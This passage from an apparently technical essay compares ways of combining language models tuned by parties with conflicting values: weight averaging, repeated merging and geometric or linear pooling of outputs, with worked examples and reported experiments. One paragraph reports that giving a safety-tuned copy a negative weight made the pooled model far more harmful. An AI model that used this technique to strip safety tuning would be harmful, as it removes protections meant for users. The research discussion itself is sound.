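The main language experiments used LLaMA-7b, an early model from Meta. Rame and colleagues tuned one copy to write complete summaries and another to write factually accurate ones, then compared averages of the two with models trained directly on mixtures of the two rewards. They measured hypervolume, which they defined as the area between the achieved trade-offs and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, the averaged models scored 0.367 against 0.340 for direct training, about 8 per cent worse. On Reddit posts, they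 scored 1.176 against 1.186, about 1 per cent better. Averaging also needed far fewer training runs. It still worked when training on the news task was twice as long, which the one-step argument gives no reason to expect.

These results are weaker evidence about conflicting values, because most readers want a summary to be both complete and accurate. Rame and colleagues found that soups did best against direct training when the rewards were similar, and they expect less favourable results when the rewards are fully opposed. Experiments with conflicting aims test that case more directly. Nobody knows the true Pareto front for such a model, so they used direct training as a stand-in, and a soup can match direct training without being on the front. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also proves that the second hypothesis fails in general, because merged parameters can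 miss the front under the standard KL penalty.

### The argument from fairness

Rame and colleagues also defend soups on grounds of fairness. When developers train one model on one reward, they fix the trade-offs in advance, usually with little documentation, and the result reflects the preferences of the engineers and a small group of paid raters. With a soup, people can see the possible trade-offs before choosing one, and can change the coefficients without retraining when their preferences change. Rame and colleagues suggest that this makes the process more transparent and could help parties with conflicting interests find a balance.

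The argument is strongest where each user can have a separate model. Rame and colleagues start from the premise that a single model cannot suit everyone, so they offer a range of models. When parties have to share one merged model, someone still has to pick a point in that range. Averaging weights makes this choice visible and easy to revise, which is better than hiding it in a reward, but it does not make the choice fair. Publishing the coefficients does not reveal each party's influence either. In the Thai merge, for example, Alibaba's tuning entered an equal-weight average twice.

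Averaging weights also helps only if some of the possible averages are good compromises. If all the parties would prefer an outcome that no average produces, letting them choose among the averages does not give them what they want.

### A compromise that both parties would reject

In a simple example, a model has only two parameters, x and y. Party 1's loss is x² + 9y², so its ideal point is (0, 0) and it cares nine times as much about y as about x. Party 2's loss is 9(x − 1)² + (y − 1)², so its ideal point is (1, 1) and it cares nine times as much about x as about y. Each party tunes its copy to its ideal point, and the organiser averages the copies with equal coefficients.

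| Model | Party 1's loss | Party 2's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1's copy (0, 0) | 0 | 10 |
| Party 2's copy (1, 1) | 10 | 0 |
| Plain average (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Best point for the average aim (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both parties prefer (0.9, 0.1) to the average. Two negotiators would reach it by trading. Party 1 would concede on x, which it cares little about, and party 2 would concede on y. Averaging takes the midpoint on every coordinate, so it doesn't reach that point.

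Changing the coefficients does not help. Every average of the two copies has the form (t, t), which gives party 1 a loss of 10t² and party 2 a loss of 10(1 − t)². Setting t = 0.3 reduces party 1's loss to 0.9 but leaves party 2 with a loss of 4.9. The first working hypothesis holds throughout, since each party's loss is 2.5 under the plain average and averages 5 across the two copies. A merge can therefore satisfy this hypothesis and still be a poor outcome for every party.

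The length of training also matters. Suppose the base model is at (1, 0), where each party's loss is 1, and both parties take gradient steps with η = 0.05 before the organiser merges their copies.

| Steps before merging | Merged model | Loss for each party |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.93 |
| 2 | (0.905, 0.095) | 0.90 |
| 5 | (0.80, 0.20) | 1.01 |
| 10 | (0.67, 0.33) | 1.41 |
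| Until each copy is ideal | (0.50, 0.50) | 2.50 |

After one step, the merged model is identical to the one joint training would produce. Joint training would then continue to (0.9, 0.1) and stop. The merged model passes close to that point but keeps moving, and after five steps both parties are worse off than with the untuned base, even though each party's own copy has improved at every step. If the base is instead (0, 1), which is worse and gives each party a loss of 9, merging the finished copies reduces that loss to 2.5.

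### What the original analysis assumed

Rame and colleagues also analysed quadratic rewards, because any smooth reward is roughly quadratic when the copies stay close together. In their simplest case, each party cares equally about every direction in weight space, so its reward falls by k_i times the squared distance from its ideal θ_i. The parties then can't gain by trading concessions between directions, and some average of the copies is always optimal. The best coefficients are proportional to μ_i k_i, where μ_i is the weight given to party i's aim.

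Even in this favourable case, equal coefficients may not give the parties' rewards equal weight. If party 1's reward is four times as steep as party 2's, the organiser needs coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2 to weight them equally. With coefficients of 0.5 each, the merged model maximises a sum in which party 2's reward has four times the weight of party 1's. This happens because a fully tuned copy reflects where a party's reward is highest but not how steeply it falls away from that point, whereas a single gradient step reflects both.

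Their second case allows different steepness in different directions, as in the example with x and y. Let M be the largest ratio between the two parties' steepness in any one direction. If each party loses the same amount Δ by moving from its own ideal to the other's, the best average falls short of the true optimum by at most

$$\frac{\mu^2(1-\mu)^2(M-1)^2}{\mu(1-\mu)(M-1)^2+M}\,\Delta$$

where μ and 1 − μ are the weights on the two aims. With M = 1 the shortfall is zero. In the example μ = 0.5, M = 9 and Δ = 10, which gives 1.6, exactly the gap between 2.5 and 0.9. The example is therefore as bad as the bound permits for those values.

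How closely real models resemble it is an empirical question. No single parameter of a language model corresponds to an issue that parties could trade over, and nobody has a reliable value of M for models tuned by parties with different values. The summarisation results suggest a small shortfall for similar rewards. Rame and colleagues' reasoning implies that more diverse rewards should differ more in curvature, which would allow a larger shortfall.

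They trace the shortfall to the use of one coefficient for all parameters. If party 2 had a coefficient of 0.9 on x and 0.1 on y, the average would be (0.9, 0.1). Fisher-weighted merging, an older method, approximates this by giving each copy more weight on the parameters that seem to matter most to it, but the estimates take a lot of computation for networks with billions of parameters. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) chooses separate coefficients for each layer, depending on the text, but it combines the copies' internal activations, so it has to keep the copies.

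### Tuning on mixed rewards

Another repair, used by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Merge and Guide*, is to train each copy on a "backbone" reward that mixes all the parties' rewards but favours one of them. With two parties, the first copy's reward might be 60 per cent party 1's and 40 per cent party 2's, and the second copy's the reverse.

In the example with x and y, the two copies then settle at about (0.86, 0.07) and (0.93, 0.14). Both have already made most of the trade, and their average, about (0.89, 0.11), gives each party a loss of 0.90. With a mixture of 80 and 20 per cent, the copies end up further apart, but their average still gives each party a loss of only 0.95.

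The organiser also has to adjust the coefficients. If β is the favoured reward's share in each mixture and μ is the weight that party 1's aim should have, the first copy's coefficient is

$$\lambda = \frac{\beta + \mu - 1}{2\beta - 1}$$

For β = 0.6 and μ = 0.7, the coefficients are 1.5 and −0.5, so the result is no longer an average. Mixtures close to equal work well for balanced compromises, but the organiser must extrapolate to reach lopsided ones.

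Xie and colleagues prove that their method beats rewarded soups over a wide range of preferences centred on equal weights. The proof assumes rewards that are equally steep in all directions, and soups whose coefficients equal the preference weights. In that setting, an ordinary soup with better coefficients would be optimal, so the theorem provides little evidence about missed trades.

The experiments are more informative. Xie and colleagues tuned Meta's Llama-2 7B on three pairs of rewards and measured hypervolume, defined so that higher is better.

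| Pair of rewards | Rewarded soups | Backbone rewards | Direct training on combined rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and humorous | 8.538 | 9.457 | 8.386 |
| Faithful and well summarised | 2.048 | 2.563 | 2.032 |
| Helpful and harmless | 6.053 | 6.873 | 5.841 |

Backbone rewards did best on all three pairs, though some of the gain may come from an extra step in which Xie and colleagues moved the merged parameters further from the base model than the average. Direct training came last each time, even though it explicitly optimises the combined reward. The fact that the original soups roughly matched direct training is therefore not strong evidence that they reached the Pareto front.

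If the parties have different values, this repair requires each to tune its copy partly for the others. The hospital would need access to the publisher's reward and would have to train its copy to score well on it. The parties can still keep their data to themselves and leave the final coefficients undecided, but none of them would have a copy tuned only for its own aims.

### Merging during training

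The parties can instead keep their own rewards and merge more often. In *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) train each copy for m steps, average the copies, and restart all of them from the average. This is joint training on the combined reward when m = 1 and the weights are fixed. It is a rewarded soup when m equals the total number of steps. Values in between limit how far the copies drift apart before the next merge.

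In *MapReduce LoRA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an ordinary soup as a single pass of this process and argue that repeated passes converge to the optimum of the average reward. In the example with x and y, this is only approximately true when the step size stays fixed. With η = 0.05 and a merge after every two steps, the process settles at about (0.84, 0.16), where each party loses 0.94. With ten steps between merges, it settles at about (0.61, 0.39), where each loses 1.77. Both results are better than the single merge of finished copies, but neither is the optimum.

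Ghari and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by shrinking the step size as training proceeds. They assume bowl-shaped losses, which language models do not have, and bound the remaining shortfall. When every copy trains in every round, the bound contains a term proportional to (m − 1)², which accounts for the error from waiting between merges. Another term grows with the gap between what the parties could achieve separately and what they can achieve together, so parties with similar aims converge faster.

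In practice, the most frequent merging was not the best. Ghari and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-3B to summarise Reddit posts under three rewards for 160 steps, merging every 40 steps. The average score, which also included a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries, was 0.485, compared with 0.473 for a rewarded soup and 0.453 for training on combined rewards. Chen and colleagues report much larger gains for Llama-2 7B after three rounds, of 43 per cent on helpfulness and 137 per cent on harmlessness. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary.

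Repeated merging comes closer than a single merge to averaging the parties' aims, but it loses some of the advantages of soups. The parties have to coordinate throughout training, and the organiser has to choose the merging coefficients before the first merge, since every later round builds on them. If a party dislikes the result, changing the coefficients at the end will not undo the earlier compromises, because its final copy already contains them.

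## The view that the parties' outputs should be combined instead

An organiser who wants to be able to revise the compromise can leave the parties' copies unmerged and combine their outputs. For each request, every copy assigns probabilities to the possible replies, and the organiser pools these into one policy. The organiser can change the parties' shares from one request to the next because no copy contains an earlier compromise. This resembles the conclusion-based procedure, since each party decides privately how the model should reply and the group aggregates only the results.

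The main argument for combining outputs comes from Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. They show that, under the usual KL penalty, one way of pooling outputs gives the best possible policy for a weighted sum of the parties' rewards, which weight averaging is not guaranteed to do.

### From rewards to a geometric mean

Written as a formula, the best policy for party i under the KL penalty is

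$$\pi_i(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_i(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r_i(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here Z_i(x) rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r_i(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_i(x)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which replies the party prefers. Anyone with the tuned copy and the base model can therefore work out the party's preferences without access to its reward.

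Now suppose the organiser wants the best policy for the weighted sum Σ w_i r_i, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The same formula applies, with the weighted sum in place of a single reward. Substituting the expression for r_i and dropping the constants gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\prod_i\left(\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{w_i} = \;\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}$$

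The base model cancels because the weights sum to one. The result, after rescaling, is the weighted geometric mean of the parties' policies, which is called geometric pooling. Shi and colleagues call their method multi-objective decoding.

In the textbook case with β = 1, an evenly split base model and rewards of 1 and 0, party 1's copy answers 73 per cent of the time and the other two 27 per cent. Geometric pooling with equal weights gives 42 per cent, exactly the same as tuning on the average reward. Linear pooling also gives 42 per cent after rounding. If party 1 scores an answer 3 instead of 1, geometric pooling rises to 58 per cent and linear pooling to only 50. Linear pooling cannot go above 51 per cent, however strongly party 1 feels. Geometric pooling therefore keeps the strength of a party's preference, which linear pooling mostly loses.

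The derivation assumes that the parties start from the same base model and use the same penalty β. If their penalties differ, the geometric mean is the best policy for Σ w_i r_i/β_i, so a party that halves its penalty doubles its influence. The derivation also assumes that each copy is optimal for its party. Shi and colleagues show that the loss from imperfect tuning, in units of β, is at most 2e^C L, where L is the largest error in any log-probability and C limits how far the copies have moved from the base. The bound may be weak for long replies, because the errors for individual words can add up.

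A different penalty leads to a different mean. If the parties swap the order of the two policies in the KL penalty, for example, the best policy is close to a weighted harmonic mean. An organiser who adopts this argument therefore cannot choose the pooling rule freely, because the parties' penalty determines it.

### Two ways to pool three replies

With more than two possible replies, the pooling rules can give very different results. In this example, parties A and B have each tuned a copy of the model for the textbook request, and the model can give full instructions, explain copy protection in general terms, or refuse.

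| | Full instructions | General explanation | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Party B | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Linear pooling | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.405 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Geometric pooling multiplies the two probabilities for each reply and takes the square root. This gives 0.089, 0.19 and 0.089. The organiser then divides each number by their sum.

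*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) describes linear pooling as equivalent to a random dictatorship, in which the group picks one member at random and follows that member's view. Most users would therefore get either A's favourite reply or B's. Under geometric pooling, the most likely reply is the general explanation, which is neither party's favourite. If the base model treats the three replies equally and β = 1, A's probabilities correspond to rewards of 4.4 for A's favourite, 2.9 for the general explanation and 0 for B's favourite. B's rewards are the reverse. The general explanation is the best compromise because its average reward is 2.9, compared with 2.2 for each of the other replies.

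Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, call linear pooling coverage-seeking and geometric pooling consensus-seeking. They show that both rules minimise a weighted sum of KL divergences between the pooled distribution π and each party's distribution π_i, but in opposite directions. Linear pooling minimises Σ w_i KL(π_i‖π), which is large when π rarely produces a reply that some party favours. Geometric pooling minimises Σ w_i KL(π‖π_i), which is large when π often produces a reply that is very unlikely under some party's distribution.

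If a party tuned its copy π_i with a KL penalty and that copy is optimal, accepting the policy π instead lowers its objective by exactly β KL(π‖π_i). The sum that geometric pooling minimises is therefore the parties' weighted total loss. In the example, with β = 1, each party loses 1.00 under geometric pooling and 1.22 under linear pooling, so both would choose the geometric rule.

However, geometric pooling also gives each party something close to a veto. If B lowers its probability for full instructions from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 and moves the difference to refusal, the pooled probability of full instructions falls from 24 to 3 per cent, whereas under linear pooling it stays at about 40 per cent. If one party gives a reply a probability of zero, geometric pooling rules it out. Some parties would want this protection against replies they consider intolerable, but it also lets a single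 party block a reply that everyone else wants.

Lee and colleagues asked whether pooling can make every member better off than it would be alone. They measure a member's welfare by the average log-probability that its own distribution gives to the group's outcomes. Suppose A gives the three replies probabilities of 0.30, 0.699 and 0.001, and B gives them 0.001, 0.699 and 0.30. Geometric pooling raises the general explanation, which both parties favour, from 69.9 to 95 per cent and removes most of the probability on the two replies they disagree about. Each party's welfare therefore rises from −0.62 to −0.53. Lee and colleagues prove that such gains are impossible under linear pooling, and also when there are two members and only two outcomes. But their measure leaves out the penalty for drifting from the base model. If a party's welfare includes that penalty, its own copy is the best policy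 it can have, so any pooling with a party that disagrees makes it worse off.

### What the axioms support

Statisticians studied opinion pooling long before language models, mostly for experts who disagree about facts. In Dietrich and List's theorem, linear pooling follows from independence and a unanimity condition. Geometric pooling violates independence but satisfies external Bayesianity, which *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) discusses. This property means that if all members receive the same new information, the result is the same whether they update their opinions before pooling or the group updates the pooled opinion afterwards.

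This property would matter to the organiser of a merge when adding a safeguard that all the parties accept. For example, the safeguard might divide the probability of full instructions by ten and rescale the other probabilities.

| | Full instructions | General explanation | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling, safeguard added to each copy | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Linear pooling, safeguard added to the pool | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
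| Geometric pooling, either order | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

Under linear pooling, whether the model is more likely to explain or to refuse depends on whether the safeguard is applied before or after pooling, so whoever sets the order controls the result. In the first row, the safeguard shifts most of the probability in A's copy to the general explanation but hardly changes B's copy. In the second row, it is applied to a pool in which refusal is already common. Additional tuning on a shared reward has the same mathematical form as the safeguard, since it multiplies each probability by a factor and rescales.

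Axioms alone do not fully justify geometric pooling. Other rules are also externally Bayesian and respect unanimity, and Dietrich and List conclude that geometric pooling still lacks a fully compelling characterisation. They think linear pooling can be defended on procedural grounds, because it represents the members' opinions fairly, and geometric pooling on epistemic grounds when the members have the same information. When members have private information, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them, since agreement between independent sources should make the group more confident than any of its members.

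Only part of this reasoning applies to values. A hospital and a publisher that disagree about a reply may know the same facts but want different things, in which case there may be no correct answer for the pool to approximate. The derivation from rewards is a better argument for geometric pooling. But it depends on accepting a weighted sum of rewards as the group's aim, and a party that wants every view to be represented in proportion to its weight could reasonably prefer the random dictatorship.

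### Wordings and reasons

Because geometric pooling violates independence, the result depends on how the organiser divides up the possible replies. This matters for language models, which can express one decision in many ways. Suppose two copies both refuse a request 90 per cent of the time but favour different wordings:

| | Refusal, wording 1 | Refusal, wording 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
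| Party B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Linear pooling | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The parties agree on how often to answer, but geometric pooling more than triples that rate because it treats their two differently worded refusals as a disagreement. Copies of one base model tend to share its phrasing, which should make such cases less extreme, but parties that tune on their own documents may well teach their copies different styles of phrasing.

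Combining conclusions also leaves the group without agreed reasons. In the original textbook case, linear pooling at least kept the probabilities for lawfulness, harm and answering coherent. Geometric pooling may make them incoherent if it pools each question separately. Suppose each of the three parties gives a probability of 0.97 to its own row of the table and 0.01 to each of the other three consistent rows. Pooling the copies' answers to each question geometrically then gives 0.79 that the request is lawful, 0.79 that answering does more good than harm, and 0.13 that the model should answer. These beliefs are inconsistent, because two claims with probabilities of 0.79 must both be true with a probability of at least 0.57, well above the 0.13 given for answering. Pooling over whole rows would avoid this, but a deployed model receives one question at a time.

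### Compromises that no average of the parameters reaches

Shi and colleagues also argue against weight averaging directly. Their Theorem 2 shows that, under the KL penalty and many related ones, sometimes no average of the copies' weights is optimal, contrary to the assumption behind rewarded soups. They prove this by constructing a small network as a counterexample.

The network chooses among three replies, and each reply's score is in effect the product of two parameters in successive layers. Three parties each give a reward of 1 to a different reply and 0 to the others, with β = 1 and a base model that gives the replies equal probability. In each party's copy, both parameters for that party's favourite reply are 1 and all the others are 0. Averaging the copies' parameters with coefficients λ_1, λ_2 and λ_3 therefore gives the replies scores of λ_1², λ_2² and λ_3².

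For objectives with weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best policy needs scores of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, or those numbers with the same constant added to each. The coefficients would have to be the square roots of these scores, which add up to at least 1.39. The coefficients of an average must add up to one, so no average of the copies gives the best policy. Geometric pooling does, because it averages the scores rather than the parameters that produce them.

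The theorem proves that such a network exists, but not that the loss is large or that language models behave the same way. In this network, averaging with coefficients of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 gives the replies probabilities of 0.27, 0.30 and 0.42, while the best policy gives them 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45. On the combined objective, the merged network falls short of the best policy by about 0.005, compared with 0.037 for the untuned base. An organiser could easily accept that loss to run one model instead of three.

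Averaging the copies' weights is sometimes equivalent to combining their outputs. The last step in most language models is a linear layer that turns the network's internal state into a score for each possible next word, followed by a function that turns the scores into probabilities. If the copies differ only in this layer, they all reach the same internal state, and averaging their weights is equivalent to geometrically pooling their next-word probabilities. When tuning changes earlier layers, the two methods can give different results. Shi and colleagues show that reversing certain signs in a copy's attention layers leaves its outputs unchanged but noticeably worsens the averaged model.

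### What the experiments found

For their main comparison, Shi and colleagues tuned three copies of Llama-2 7B, one each to be helpful, harmless and humorous, and scored the results with the corresponding reward models. With the three copies weighted equally, combining their outputs gave an average score of 0.44, which was 12.8 per cent higher than the 0.39 from averaging their parameters, though the separate scores were less clear-cut.

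| Model | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy tuned for helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Copy tuned for harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Copy tuned for humour | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Weight averaging | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Pooled outputs | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

A party that cared only about helpfulness would prefer weight averaging, and the other two would prefer pooled outputs, so neither method is better for everyone. Across ten weightings of the rewards, pooling had the higher weighted score in seven. Weight averaging had the higher score in the other three, including both in which helpfulness had more than half the weight. The 12.8 per cent gain also depends on where each reward's zero point is set. Adding one point to every score would leave all preferences unchanged but reduce the gain to less than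 4 per cent.

More surprisingly, the copy tuned only for humour and the copy tuned only for harmlessness each have a higher average than either combination. This is consistent with the mathematics, which concerns rewards minus the penalty for drifting from the base model, because the scores leave out that penalty. Shi and colleagues say they could not measure the drift directly for their method. But an organiser who wanted only the highest average reward would have done better to pick the humorous copy than to combine all three.

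Other experiments favour pooling more clearly. Shi and colleagues tuned copies of Mistral-7B for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity under four penalties, and stopped tuning early so that the copies were not optimal. Averaged over five quality scores, pooling beat weight averaging under all four penalties, by 1.6 to 4.7 points on scores of 51 to 60. Pooling beat the best single copy under two of the four.

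Unlike weight averaging, pooling can also combine models of different sizes, as long as they divide text into the same units. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter code model with two 13-billion-parameter general models. With most of the weight on the code model, the combination scored 45.1 on a programming test, compared with 41.7 for the code model alone, and produced much less toxic text. The theory only loosely supports this result, because the three models did not come from tuning one base on three rewards.

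The same flexibility lets an organiser use a party's copy against that party's aims. Shi and colleagues gave a copy tuned for safety a negative weight and raised the weight of a copy tuned for general quality to compensate. The combination was far more harmful than the quality copy alone, with a harmlessness score as low as −14.9, compared with −8.3. When they averaged the copies' parameters instead, using the more extreme weights, the resulting model produced only a repeated word.

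### Hidden second choices

The derivation works because the KL penalty leaves some information about a party's second choices in its policy. Without a suitable penalty this information is lost, and Shi and colleagues prove that no method working from the tuned policies can then guarantee a good compromise. Their example has four replies and two parties that tune with no penalty.

| | Party 1's reward | Party 2's reward | Average |
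|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Reply 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reply 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply 4 | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Party 1's copy always gives reply 1 and party 2's always gives reply 2, although reply 4 would be the best compromise. If replies 3 and 4 swapped rewards, both copies would stay the same, but the best compromise would be reply 3. Any method that starts from these copies must give the same result in both cases, so it must miss the best compromise in at least one.

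With a KL penalty, β = 1 and a uniform base model, the copies would also give some probability to the other replies. Geometric pooling would give 0.35 to reply 4 and 0.22 to each of the others. The general theorem covers penalties that do not become infinitely steep as a reply's probability approaches zero, such as total variation and chi-squared. It applies to both weight averaging and pooling, so it is not a reason to prefer either.

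In practice, a weak KL penalty can still hide second choices. With β = 0.1, party 1's ideal copy gives reply 2 a probability of about two in a billion, and the pooled result depends on that number being right. During tuning, the copy would almost never produce reply 2, so it would have little opportunity to learn the correct value. Parties that want a compromise therefore have a reason to use a stronger penalty.

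### The cost of running several models

Shi and colleagues suggest tuning only small add-on modules, so that the copies can share the base model's parameters and take up less memory. Linear pooling over whole replies needs only one copy to run per reply, since the organiser can draw one party at random and have its copy write all of it.

Geometric pooling is much harder over whole replies, because rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. Shi and colleagues therefore work word by word, choosing the next word with the highest weighted product of probabilities. Chan and colleagues show how far a word-by-word method can depart from the true pool. They prompted GPT-2, a small model, with "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and pooled its continuations to find people who fit both.

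Word-by-word pooling gave too much probability to generic continuations such as "a great guy", because both prompts make the opening words likely. It gave too little to "Carl Sagan", although the full name is likely under both. Chan and colleagues compared the results with the probabilities from a single prompt that asked for a favourite physicist and author. The correlation was 0.958 for pooling whole continuations and 0.090 for word-by-word pooling. If the parties' values conflict, a similar error would favour bland openings that every party accepts, regardless of how the reply continues.

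Their remedy is to develop many partial replies in parallel, weight each by how well it fits the pool, and periodically copy the promising ones and drop the rest. As the number of partial replies grows, the result approaches the true pool, but the method needs more computation. On the tasks they tested, geometric pooling consistently beat averaging probabilities. However, those tasks measured accuracy, and a rule that helps models agree on a correct answer may not be the fairest one for parties with different values.

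### Fusing the replies of moral agents

Some researchers combine finished texts instead of probabilities. In *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-Agent System and Combinatorial Fusion*, Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026) tuned five copies of a 12-billion-parameter model towards authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. They worried that simply blending the five replies would produce diluted or incoherent answers, so they used another language model to break each reply into short moral claims.

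A classifier then scores every claim on each of the five values. For each of the 26 groups of two or more values, the system combines either the scores or the rankings based on them, and picks the highest-placed claim. It keeps the best of the 26 candidates and rewrites that claim as an answer to the user. Wu and colleagues measured how much the system's answers overlapped in wording with answers that people had revised. Their best version scored 0.169, compared with 0.138 for the best single copy, 0.132 for a direct blend of the five replies and 0.145 for Dognin and colleagues' 2025 fusion method. Combining rankings worked slightly better than combining scores.

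These gains are hard to interpret because the system chooses among the 26 candidates by comparing them with the human answer, and its choice is then scored on similarity to that same answer. A deployed system would not have that answer. The final reply also rests on a single moral claim, even when the five copies began with several incompatible ones. An organiser can combine text from models that share no parameters or vocabulary, but one finished reply from each copy contains even less information about second choices than the copy's probabilities do.

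## The view that merging aggregates judgments inside the network

Combining the copies' outputs uses only their conclusions, whereas averaging their parameters changes the computation that leads to a conclusion. A network computes its reply in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called features, to the next. Some features may track reasons relevant to a decision, such as whether a request is lawful. If averaging the copies' parameters also averages their features, the merged network first combines the parties' views on these reasons, and its later layers compute a decision from the result. Merging would then resemble the premise-based procedure, in which a group settles each reason and derives its conclusion from those judgments.

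In the textbook case, two of the three parties accept each reason, so this view suggests that the merged model would answer, whereas combining the parties' conclusions suggests that it would refuse. The view depends on averaged parameters producing averaged features, and on some of those features representing reasons. There is much more evidence on the first condition than on the second.

### From averaged parameters to averaged features

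Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found that averaged parameters often do give averaged features, at least approximately. They call the property cross-task linearity. For two copies of one base model with parameters θ_1 and θ_2, it states that

$$f^{(\ell)}\big(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2\big) \;\approx\; \alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_1) + (1-\alpha) f^{(\ell)}(\theta_2)$$

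for every layer ℓ and every α between 0 and 1, where f^(ℓ)(θ) stands for the features in layer ℓ.

To test it, Zhou and colleagues tuned copies on different tasks, merged them in pairs, and compared the merged model's features with the average of the two copies' features on each input. They measured the cosine similarity between the two and the ratio of their lengths, which equals 1 when the lengths match. They tested small networks for rotated digits, an image classifier called ResNet-18, larger image models called vision transformers, and T5, an older language model from Google. The merged and averaged features pointed in almost the same direction, and the length ratios clustered around 1.

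Another experiment comes closer to the premise-based procedure. Zhou and colleagues averaged two copies' features at one layer of a vision transformer, then ran the average through the base model's remaining layers. The averaged features supported both copies' tasks, whereas features from either copy alone supported only one.

The effect was stronger when the base model had been trained for longer, and also when the tuning tasks resembled its original training. Similarity between the two tuning tasks made little difference. This is encouraging for parties with different aims, although the tasks differed mainly in their inputs, and no two copies had learned to give opposite answers to the same request. Zhou and colleagues also left large language models to future work.

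Two papers from 2026 offer indirect evidence on language models. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to carry out tasks in simulated apps, one on easier tasks and one on harder ones. On partial credit for each task, the merged models scored somewhat closer to the average of the two copies than to the better copy. This fits averaged features, but McClendon measured behaviour and not features. Im, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough*, found that merging five times during training, instead of once at the end, improved simple addition of the updates on all four language models they tried. That also fits, because frequent merging keeps the copies close together. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a single output number, the main term of the error is at most

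$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$$

where λ_max measures how sharply the network's output curves. Halving the distance between the copies makes this term four times smaller.

However, cross-task linearity applies to the last layer as well as the earlier ones. If it holds there, the merged model's scores for its possible replies are the averages of the copies' scores, which amounts to geometric pooling of the outputs. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why averaging image classifiers and averaging their output scores lead to similar accuracy. So the same evidence supports both the view that merging combines reasons and the view that it combines conclusions.

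### When the two procedures coincide

The two views agree completely in the linear regime, where tuning changes the parameters so little that a straight-line approximation around the base model describes the network well:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + (\theta-\theta_0)^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

Here f can be any feature or any output score. Substituting the merged parameters gives

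$$f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_i\lambda_i\tau_i\Big) \approx f(x;\theta_0)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,\tau_i^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0) \approx \sum_i\lambda_i f(x;\theta_i)$$

since the coefficients sum to one. An organiser can average the parameters, the features or the scores and get the same scores each time. It makes no difference whether the parties combine their reasons before or after the network draws a conclusion from them, so there is nothing left for the two views to dispute.

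Ordinary tuning does not always stay in this regime. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight tasks, then added the eight updates both to the real network and to its straight-line approximation. With the smallest version of CLIP, average accuracy rose from 48.4 to 71.4 per cent in the real network but only to 57.1 per cent in the approximation. With the largest, it rose from 64.4 to 85.1 per cent in the real network and to 75.2 per cent in the approximation. The approximation therefore reproduced about 40 to 50 per cent of the gain.

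Zhou and colleagues reply that cross-task linearity is a looser property. It compares the merged model with the two copies and doesn't require the approximation around the base model to reproduce either copy. Both findings can be true, because a curved function may be nearly straight between two particular points.

The parties could also agree to tune a linear approximation of the model instead of the model itself. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did this, the merged model's accuracy was 76.5 per cent at the smallest size and 88.5 per cent at the largest, higher than when ordinarily tuned models were merged.

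They themselves argue that merging works because each update changes the network's behaviour only on the inputs of its own task, a property they call weight disentanglement. This explanation does not use the linear regime. The definition of weight disentanglement assumes that the tasks share no inputs, so it could describe a hospital that tunes on medical requests and a publisher that tunes on copyright, but not three parties that have all tuned on the textbook request.

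### A network with two reasons

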